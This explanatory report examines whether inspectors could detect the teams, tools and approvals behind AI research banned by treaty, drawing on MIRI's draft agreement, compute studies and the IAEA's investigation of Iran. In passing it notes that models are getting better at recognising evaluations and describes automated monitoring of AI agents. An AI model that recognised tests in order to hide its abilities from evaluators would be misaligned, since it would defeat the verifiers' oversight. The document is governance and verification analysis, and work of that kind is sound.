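# Can outside verifiers detect the organisation behind a prohibited AI capability?

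## What verifiers would look for, and why

In arms control and in proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), verification means finding out whether a party to a rule is keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, applies the word to any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Inspectors have checked missiles, reactors and chemical plants for decades, but there is little practice yet with AI. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations inside each other's data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

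Suppose an AI company with two thousand employees has accepted a ban on researching methods for training a large model across many small, scattered sites, which would let a developer work outside the data centres that inspectors watch. Even if the company is cheating, an inspector may find no forbidden model, because the researchers may have no results yet, or only a method that fits in a few pages of notes. The inspector may have better luck looking for signs of the organisation doing the work, such as a dozen engineers whose project is missing from the staff directory, a code repository that only they can open, a block of chips reserved under a project number, or a legal department memorandum on where the ban stops. If a state had signed the ban, inspectors would look for the same kinds of signs in its laboratories and ministries. Nuclear inspectors used traces of this sort to reconstruct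 Iran's weapons organisation.

The company has given up a prohibited capability, which is an AI ability, or the research leading to it, that a treaty, law or binding commitment forbids a party to develop. The inspector is a verifier, meaning anyone outside the developer's chain of command who checks compliance.

Testing finished models would be more direct than studying staff lists, but it comes late. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want warning signs that are reliable and that appear before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Predicting a model's capabilities before it is trained can't replace testing them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have preferred to limit AI systems by what they can do, but they concede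 that nobody can make such predictions confidently. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which is harder than controlling training alone.

### Preparatory infrastructure

Preparatory infrastructure is the dedicated teams, specialised tools and advance approvals that sustained work on a prohibited capability would need.

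Verifiers looking for a team would look for its staff, the reporting lines above them and the access lists that determine who may open which files and enter which rooms. An access list can be more useful to an inspector than an organisation chart, because managers can leave a project off the chart but still have to give its members access.

Tools are things the project needs that the rest of the company does not already have. At an AI developer, these could be custom training code, custom training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises a skill and receives a score), a test suite that measures whether the skill is improving, or a computing cluster reserved for the project.

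Approvals are the decisions that let the work go ahead, such as a budget, an allocation of computing time, a legal opinion that the ban does not apply, or an exemption from the company's own safety policy. They are the most direct evidence of whether management knew.

The term leaves out the finished capability, meaning a model that can already do the forbidden thing or a method that already works. It also leaves out general capacity. Any large developer has skilled engineers and many chips, and could redirect them to prohibited work within weeks, but until someone does so they show only what the company could do. Intent is also separate, because a minister may want a forbidden system and never assign anyone to it, and a research group may start prohibited work without meaning to. For large training runs, the draft by Scher and colleagues presumes intent. The parties would assume that anyone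 who breaks the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

The definition is hard to apply to a team that measures how well its company's models can do AI research, so that the company notices in time if they become dangerously good at it. Such a team has dedicated staff, a test suite and a computing budget, so it looks much like a team trying to build the ability. Its test suite counts as a specialised tool, because a builder would need one too. The team itself does not count as part of a building effort so long as its scores go to the people who decide on safeguards. If the scores also help engineers choose the next training run, it does count, so an inspector would have to trace where the results go. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body authorise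 exceptions for safety evaluations, which would at least put such a team on record.

A signed approval that nobody ever used is preparatory infrastructure, though a minor part of it. It proves that someone with authority was willing to proceed on a certain date, but not that work followed. A legal opinion may exist only because a cautious manager wanted to know the legal limits. Whether the signature is itself a breach depends on the wording of the rule. A ban on funding prohibited research would not obviously cover an unspent budget, but a ban on "seeking to develop" something might.

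A general-purpose cluster of any size falls outside the definition because it would serve permitted work equally well. It meets the definition when someone reserves it for the prohibited project or configures it in a way that only that project needs. A treaty can still require owners to declare all large clusters. Inspectors can enforce this capacity rule without inferring anything about preparations.

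### What is banned and what is only proposed

The clearest prohibitions now in force are in the European Union's AI Act, and they apply to practices. Eight have applied since February 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The newest took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate imagery of real people without their consent (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) forbids placing a system that generates this material on the market, putting it into service or using it, but does not list development. A company that had hired a team and written the training code, but had neither released nor used the system, would not yet be covered by that wording.

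Enforcement has begun at the same stage. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of such apps on their services. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can fine violators up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. None of this requires finding a hidden team, though evidence of preparation would still help a regulator decide where to look.

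Companies also make voluntary commitments about what they will and will not build. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by LaForge and Orr, who consider such commitments insufficient and want governments to agree on international red lines. An auditor can check whether a company is keeping a voluntary commitment while it stands, but the commitment does not make a capability prohibited, because the company can withdraw it unilaterally.

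Bans on developing very advanced AI are still proposals. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes United States legislation that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. President Trump, however, says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. He and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the summit included the agreement, so an inspector would have no text to apply. The two governments' other talks have covered warning each other of safety problems and sharing ways to test advanced systems. Their emergency channel for serious AI incidents was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine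 partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that seeks a halt to superintelligence development, have drafted a possible ban on research, though they say the political will for it does not exist. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, sit as the first members of its Executive Council and supervise a technical body that runs the inspections.

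The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of models that existed before the agreement the ceiling is 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run beforehand and hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list.
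- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations. The draft would also require owners to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip) in a declared facility open to inspectors.

Limits on computation alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer could then train it without oversight. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build, methods for training outside monitored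 facilities, better AI chips, and advances in making them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would decide which restricted research may continue under monitoring and which must stop.

Article VIII(4) comes closest to covering preparatory infrastructure. It forbids the parties to assist or encourage prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing controlled tools or chips. A state could therefore breach the agreement through a grant or a lease, even if the researchers worked in another country.

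To check the research rules, the draft provides for interviews with researchers, tracking of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors stationed inside selected organisations. It protects and rewards whistleblowers. It allows inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year on any one party's territory. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites while they are members.

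The approval rule would also help inspectors. Every lawful run above 10^22 FLOP would have signatures from outside the company, so an internal approval for a run of that size with no matching outside signature would itself be suspicious.

### Violators and verifiers

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with a treaty banning certain AI research, but leaves open exactly which research it should ban. He considers three kinds of violator.

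The first type of developer is a state running a secret project, with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. The verifier may not know that the project exists, so the main task is to discover it. The second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is very good at building AI, generally obeys the law and is well known. The verifier knows where it is and has to find out what happens inside. The third is scattered academics and other researchers with few resources, some ideologically motivated. If they advance at all, Scher expects them to do so slowly, through many small contributions, or else through a new approach to AI.

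Known developers and secret projects can overlap more than the list suggests. A declared developer is an organisation that the verifier knows about and that has accepted some form of monitoring. A covert project is work hidden from the verifier, and it can take place inside a declared developer as easily as in a military laboratory. Even an inspector with an office in the developer's building and access to most of its rooms may still be looking for undisclosed work.

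Verifiers differ in what information they can get. A rival state can use national technical means (satellites, intercepts and other intelligence methods that need no cooperation from the other side), but it cannot demand to see a payroll. An international inspectorate has whatever rights the treaty gives it. A regulator can compel answers and impose fines within its jurisdiction, and an independent auditor can see what the law or its contract with the developer allows. Harack and colleagues call the party under scrutiny the Prover. In cooperative verification, the Prover actively tries to show that it is complying, rather than merely failing to hide.

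### The four premises

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, can be constrained in ways that independent auditors can check. If the check is to work by observing an organisation's preparations, it depends on four premises:

1. Sustained work on a prohibited capability needs an organisation: people assigned to it, tools made for it and decisions approving it.
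2. The organisation leaves evidence that outsiders can reach, whether from a distance, through inspection or through someone who talks.
3. The evidence separates prohibited from permitted work. It has to contain indicators, observable facts that are more likely if prohibited work is under way than if it is not. The likelihood ratio expresses how many times more likely; at a ratio of one, the fact is no help to the verifier.
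4. Finding nothing lowers the probability of a violation. How far it does so depends on the detection probability, the chance that a given search finds a violation that exists.

Accusing a party of cheating and clearing it depend on different premises. A verifier who finds a hidden team with a reserved cluster must rely on the third premise, because an honest developer might have the same team for an innocent reason. The accusation does not require that every violator have such a team. A verifier who finds nothing must rely heavily on the first two premises to clear the party. If a few people could do the work without special arrangements, or if the arrangements left no trace that the verifier could reach, the search would find nothing whether or not the party was cheating.

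## Whether a prohibited capability needs a dedicated organisation

Research into training a large model across scattered sites might be done by a dozen engineers with their own cluster, or by two people with a rented server. An inspector has a fair chance of noticing the dozen engineers, but the two people could pass for colleagues with a side project. Whether prohibited work needs an organisation therefore depends largely on the smallest group that could do it.

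The size of the group matters because any member might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check rules on large-scale computing, and three of them (whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work) rely on the large workforce in AI. According to the paper, it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. As an illustration, if each participant independently had a 1% chance of informing the verifier in a given year, a project of 10 people would have about a 10% chance of exposure that year, and a project of 100 would have about a 63% chance. Real participants are not independent, since managers pick people they trust, and the risk per person in a small, loyal group may be well below 1%.

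### The case for a large project

Scher cites practitioners who say that many AI ideas do well in small experiments but poorly on bigger models, so researchers need larger experiments to tell which ideas are promising. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and they require more chips, engineers to keep the chips running, and a manager willing to pay for them.

Building a frontier model takes more than ideas. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the work into engineering and research. The engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training.

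Few people can do this work well. Scher puts the number of researchers a verifier might care about between thousands, counting only the technical staff of frontier AI companies, and tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. An inspectorate could roughly keep track of that many people and notice when several of them left for an employer nobody had heard of, but it couldn't do this for tens of millions.

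A ban would also drive many researchers out of the field. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If 30,000 people had been doing the work, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 full-time researchers worldwide, still enough to staff several projects.

Because experts are rare, verifiers can work out whom to watch, but not the minimum number of people a project needs. Three of the right people may achieve more than a hundred ordinary engineers. Scher expects researchers to write down their ideas and experiments because research is difficult, and a warrant could turn up these notes. A project that runs for years also creates records when it pays staff and briefs replacements. But someone working alone keeps notes too, so a paper trail shows that research took place, but not that it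 needed an organisation.

### How little computing an innovation can take

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured the compute used to develop methods that leading developers now use. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or the earlier models on which these two build. He chose these models because they were among the best open models when released and their developers had described the training in detail.

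For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate two quantities where the paper gave enough information. The first was the total number of operations used to train every model in the paper, including variants trained only for comparison. The second was the capacity of the hardware, in operations per second. The two can differ greatly. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations, but its developers used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible operations. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to confirm that the result was unchanged.

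About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Scher puts this cap at around 10^21 FLOP. Both caps are below the thresholds at which MIRI's draft agreement would start to monitor clusters and training runs, so the monitoring would miss much of this research even where the draft made it illegal. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of eight H100s.

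Barnett counted computing, not people, but some of the papers had very few authors. Two researchers wrote the paper on AdamW, a method for adjusting a model during training, and two wrote the paper on RMSNorm, which keeps the values inside a model within a stable range. Author lists can leave out technicians and colleagues who helped, but an inspector looking for a dedicated team would still have found little in either case.

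The true requirements may be higher. Barnett included only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and many of the later tests at larger scale. He also left out everything that happens to a model after pretraining, and the internal methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which he could not examine. His totals are a lower bound on the computing that researchers used, but some researchers could probably have managed with less, since those with plenty of chips have little reason to economise.

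Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of that size would be about 60 times the size at which MIRI's draft would require owners to declare it. However, the trends come from a period when leading developers had more computing every year, and researchers hiding from inspectors would try hard to use less.

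### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best evidence that small projects are at a disadvantage. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of model behind today's main language models, and removed or replaced its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together had cut it by less than a factor of ten.

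The researchers then trained Transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, an older type of language model. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, that an early Transformer had a 352-fold advantage. They attribute a further factor of 3.7 to a change in how developers divide computing between larger models and more data. The switch to Transformers and this change together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same.

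If future innovations follow this pattern, a covert project with a few chips cannot get most of the benefit of a new method until it has a large cluster, and it may not recognise a good method when it tests one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm might even make small models worse and large ones better. A team that tested such an algorithm on eight chips would reject it.

The study's own experiments were small, though. The largest model had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the figure for 2023 depends on how far the measured trend continues beyond that size. The study covers innovations only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores.

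Researchers also disagree about why the largest gains depended on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large models, but suggests that this may be because developers were building ever larger models. If so, a group confined to a small cluster would look for different algorithms and might find some. Barnett likewise thinks that strict caps could shift research towards methods that need less computing. Past data can't settle the dispute, because the leading developers were scaling up throughout.

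A small group can make a discovery that only a large organisation can fully exploit, as happened with the Transformer. Its inventors trained every model in their original paper on one machine with eight graphics processors, using about 4 × 10^19 operations by Barnett's estimate. Seven years later, some models based on it took millions of processor hours to train.

Even an unusually efficient developer needs a large cluster for the final training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million processor hours, with a version of Llama 3.1 that took 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips and performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure. If it is correct, eight of DeepSeek's chips would have needed about 40 years to train the model, and 2,000 chips about two months.

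### How small secret weapons programmes have been

Weapons programmes show a similar gap between design and production. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether a country without nuclear secrets could design a bomb. It gave the task to a few young physicists with no weapons experience, who could use only public information. The laboratory's specialists judged their design credible. The physicists did not have to obtain nuclear material or build anything, which would have been most of the work for a real country.

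South Africa built nuclear bombs with fewer people than one might expect. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1994 that the state arms company Armscor employed about 100 people on the programme in the early 1980s. About 40 of them worked directly on the weapons, and only about 20 built the devices. By the time the government cancelled the programme in 1989, the staff had grown to about 300 and had completed six devices. The country dismantled these before President de Klerk disclosed their existence in 1993. The staff figures exclude workers at the plant that supplied the enriched uranium, which was a much larger operation.

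South Africa had a dedicated organisation with managers, budgets and guarded buildings, so its case supports the premise. But the case is also a reason not to expect such an organisation to be huge. At an AI company with 2,000 employees, a project of 40 people would be 2% of the staff.

In its BACHUS project of 1999 and 2000, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a small team build a biological production facility from commercially available parts to learn whether anyone would notice the purchases or the site. The team made only harmless material. According to press accounts published in 2001, the purchases aroused no suspicion. The team had government money and legal protection, and its members had no reason to report a crime, so BACHUS is weak evidence on whether a criminal group would stay together and keep quiet. It does suggest that a facility built from ordinary purchases can go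 unnoticed when the equipment has many lawful uses.

Research on a new training method resembles the Livermore exercise, because the product is knowledge and a few people may be enough. A frontier model needs computing on an industrial scale, much as South Africa needed enriched uranium. The comparison is weaker for a large AI developer that already has the chips. South Africa had to build an enrichment plant, but the developer can divert part of a cluster it bought for permitted work, and its purchases will look as ordinary as those in BACHUS.

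### When AI does the research

Automation could shrink the necessary group further. In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its own use of AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps) were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic did not find that Claude worked with full autonomy in any area it measured.

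These figures are self-reported, and Claude helped to produce the 26%. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) explains that one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents to identify about 15,000 research activities, a second system examined how the work was done, and a third rated the AI's contribution. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

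Outside evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The estimated speedup depends on the comparison chosen, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

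People still mattered a great deal in October. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

None of this has made Anthropic smaller. The company told the US securities regulator that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, while its headcount had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024 (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Anthropic was also gaining customers very quickly and needed people to serve them. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) summarises an internal study from October, which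 found that sales, finance and recruitment had grown faster than the technical teams. The share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026, but the study does not establish that AI was the cause.

A covert project has no customers, so it could use AI tools to keep its team small. How small depends on how much the tools increase each researcher's output, and estimates vary widely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that code quality had not changed, he infers that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave estimates of up to 12 times, which METR regarded as very weak evidence.

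If the gain were twofold, 50 people could do the work of 100, and with the invented 1% risk per person, the yearly chance of exposure would fall from 63% to 39%. If it were twelvefold, eight or nine people would be enough, and the chance would fall to about 8%. Both calculations assume the work divides neatly, and research rarely does. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. The internal study from October estimated that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions would take more than half the working week. A covert team could skip some of this checking and accept more mistakes.

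Anthropic has also described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000 while humans still choose the direction of research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Most AI research now needs both human experts and computing, but Scher considers a later stage, when AI systems are good enough at the research that it needs only computing. The list of tens of thousands of researchers would then lose most of its value to a verifier. Copies of an AI system are easy to make and harder to find than people, and some smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

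Even then, someone would have to supply the project with a sufficiently capable model and chips that inspectors were not monitoring. Large-scale use of agents also creates supervisory work, though perhaps not much. Anthropic passes every agent action on its platform through an automated monitor, and only about 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers. The tools and approvals would become more important to a verifier as the team shrank. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than intensive monitoring of people.

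A shortage of computing power might also slow an automated project. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a developer does not get the full benefit of better algorithms until it has enough computing power to use them. As Scher notes, it is not publicly known to what extent a lack of computing power limits frontier research, so nobody outside the companies can confidently say how much ten people with thousands of agents and a small cluster could achieve.

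### Capabilities that nobody set out to build

Some abilities arise from general training without a team assigned to them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to be so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. By contrast, OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026, was the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities.

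Under a ban on advanced hacking ability, an inspector at OpenAI could have looked for the people who prepared the training for hacking and the tasks they used. At Anthropic, if its account is right, there would have been no such project, and the inspector would have found engineers making a better programming assistant, which was a permitted aim.

Anthropic needed a large organisation to train Mythos Preview, but that organisation was openly building a general-purpose model, so its existence would not have been evidence of a breach. The verifier has to test the model instead. Scher's mechanisms include outside evaluations to detect unexplained gains in ability, but the evaluators need access to the model, and models are getting better at recognising tests. A treaty could also restrict training data. Scher suggests one possible rule against models that can automate AI research, which would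 limit code to 5% of the training data and require a low score on tests of research ability. Inspectors could then check both the data and the finished model for a breach.

### Where the premise holds

The assumption that a prohibited capability needs a dedicated organisation is safest when the capability requires a new model near the frontier. Someone has to assemble thousands of chips, run them for weeks or months and authorise the cost. Automation may reduce the staff required, but training still requires the cluster. If an existing developer trains the model, its ordinary organisation may supply nearly everything, so the dedicated part could be a few people and a reservation of computing time.

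The premise that a prohibited capability needs a dedicated organisation is much weaker for research on methods. Barnett's results make it plausible that two or three capable people could develop a useful technique on equipment that nobody has to declare. They might not know how well it works at scale, and Gundlach and colleagues give good reasons to think that this would put them at a disadvantage. But they could break a ban on the research itself long before anyone finds out whether the technique scales. The premise fails altogether for abilities that emerge from permitted training, because the developer doesn't need to assign anyone to work on them.

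The company that gave up research into scattered-site training could thus have broken its promise with only two engineers and a few pages of notes. To show that the method works for a large model, the engineers would eventually need many chips at several sites and colleagues to operate them. They might try to borrow a monitored cluster for this. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on such clusters for previously unknown methods. This review could expose the earlier research even if the original team had been too small for inspectors to notice.

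## How inspectors reconstructed Iran's nuclear weapons organisation

The closest precedent for outsiders uncovering the organisation behind prohibited work is the investigation of Iran by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had once had an organisation suited to developing a nuclear weapon, though it had found no weapon and no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to make one. Most of the evidence is in an annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), and the conclusions are in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

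### How suspicion grew

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it may not build nuclear weapons and has to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. In late 2002, public reports revealed that Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz and a plant at Arak for heavy water, which some reactors use. By 2004, inspectors had confirmed that Iran had been experimenting with undeclared nuclear material at undeclared sites for about two decades. A secretive civilian programme might have done the same, so these findings did not yet point to a weapons organisation.

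Iran promised full disclosure in October 2003. It let inspectors into the places they asked to visit and made people available for interviews. It admitted that bodies linked to the Ministry of Defence had taken part in some of the undeclared work, and that it had dealt with a clandestine network selling nuclear technology. One package from the network included 15 pages on making uranium metal and shaping enriched uranium into hemispheres, a shape suited to the core of a bomb. Iran said it had not asked for those pages.

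The first detailed evidence of a weapons organisation came from a member state that the IAEA did not name. In 2005 the agency learned of what it later called the "alleged studies documentation", more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. The documents covered making a uranium compound called green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning the front section of the Shahab 3 missile to hold a new payload. Some of the letters were routine exchanges between people doing the work, and the IAEA considered them consistent with the daily running of a formal programme. More than ten states also supplied information, including purchasing and financial records, details of travel by people said to be involved, and health and safety documents.

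### Teams, tools and approvals

Member states supplied most of what the IAEA knew about the teams. According to their information, Iran began secretly buying equipment in the late 1980s and then managed the undeclared work through the Physics Research Centre at Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran. A scientific committee oversaw the centre on behalf of the Ministry of Defence. By the early 2000s Iran had brought the work together in the AMAD Plan under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whose headquarters was called the "Orchid Office".

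Under the plan, Project 5 was meant to supply uranium for a secret enrichment programme, and Project 111 was meant to fit a spherical payload into the missile. Project 111's six engineering groups modelled at least 14 successive designs of the payload chamber. In May 2008 the IAEA still could not demonstrate a link between the two projects, but it later saw documents that connected them. The link was important because either project alone could have had another explanation, but together they looked much more like work on a warhead.

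Iran confirmed that it had set up the Physics Research Centre in 1989, but said the centre's purpose was to prepare the country for nuclear attacks and accidents. In 2008 it acknowledged some of the people, places and organisations named in the documents. In 2015 it confirmed a significant proportion of what the IAEA knew about organisational structures, but denied that there had been a coordinated weapons programme or that the AMAD Plan and the Orchid Office had been parts of one. Admitting that an office existed did Iran little harm as long as it could give the office a lawful purpose.

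What the inspectors themselves discovered about people came largely from interviews. They met a foreign expert who, according to a member state, had spent much of his career in his home country's nuclear weapons programme. They established from three separate sources, including the man himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Iran agreed that he had been there and said he was helping to make nanodiamonds. In 2007 a member of the supply network told inspectors that Iran had received design information for a bomb.

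The evidence on tools came from all three sources. The IAEA discovered some of the organisation's purchases and attempted purchases itself, and states told it about others. People associated with the AMAD Plan had sought high-speed switches, neutron sources and cameras fast enough to record an explosion. Several states identified a company called Kimia Maadan as a cover for the plan's chemical engineering, although it also bought goods for Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation.

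Iran told inspectors that it had developed exploding bridgewire detonators, which can set off several charges almost simultaneously. An implosion bomb needs such precision because its explosives have to squeeze the core evenly from all sides. Iran said it had developed the detonators to prevent accidents with conventional explosives, and in 2014 it gave inspectors a list of five such accidents. The IAEA determined that the accidents did not match the dates of the detonator work and were unrelated to it. However, the agency accepted that civilian and conventional military uses of the detonators were growing.

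One tool, a big cylinder for testing explosives, was large enough to appear in satellite images. According to member states, Iran installed it at the Parchin military complex in 2000 and then constructed a building around it. The IAEA bought satellite images that were consistent with this account, and used a publication by the foreign expert to confirm some of the cylinder's features. But inspectors had already visited Parchin twice in 2005 without finding anything relevant. They had used satellite images to choose which areas to visit, and none of those areas included the building.

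The inspectors had much less evidence about approvals. States told them that senior Iranian figures had belonged to the command structure and that officials had issued a "halt order" in late 2003. Staff then stayed on to write up their results, and the organisation cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. Iran itself disclosed one approval, a December 2000 decision by the Ministry of Defence to develop safer detonators. Neither IAEA report describes an order to build a bomb.

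Nuclear safeguards do require states to report some approvals. Under the IAEA's modified Code 3.1, a state must supply design information on a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides on or authorises construction. Iran accepted the rule in February 2003 and stopped applying it in March 2007, although the IAEA maintains that a state cannot withdraw from it unilaterally. The agency learned about the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow from others before Iran declared them.

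### Whether the documents were genuine

In May 2008 Iran responded to the alleged studies documentation with a 117-page assessment, in which it said the documents were forged and the data fabricated. Iran concentrated on flaws in the documents' form and format, and argued that anyone could have manipulated electronic files. It dismissed the material on the warhead's firing system as "an animation game". In a meeting the same month, however, Iran agreed that the information behind the IAEA's analysis of the payload would, if true, amount to a nuclear weapons programme, so the disagreement on that point was about whether the documents were authentic.

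The IAEA replied that the collection was too large, comprehensive and complex to be a likely forgery. This argument is not strong by itself, because a well-staffed intelligence service could have invented a thousand consistent pages, especially if it mixed in real names and addresses.

The agency's comparisons with other evidence are more persuasive. A state had reported that Iran tested a hemispherical explosive system in 2003, and its dimensions were consistent with those of the payload in the Project 111 documents. The agency also questioned the state that had supplied the documents, asking about its forensic tests and underlying sources. To identify the payload, the agency brought in experts from states that had not provided the information. They ruled out chemical weapons and every other non-nuclear payload that might be designed to explode in the air.

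In 2015 Iran showed the inspectors videos of three workshops that appeared in the documents and let them visit the two still in business. The IAEA verified that these were the workshops described and that they had matching capabilities. The visits support the documents but don't prove that anyone made warhead parts there, because a forger could have known about real workshops.

The IAEA described its sources as independent but did not publish enough for outsiders to check that claim. Intelligence services share information, so reports from ten states may come from fewer than ten original sources.

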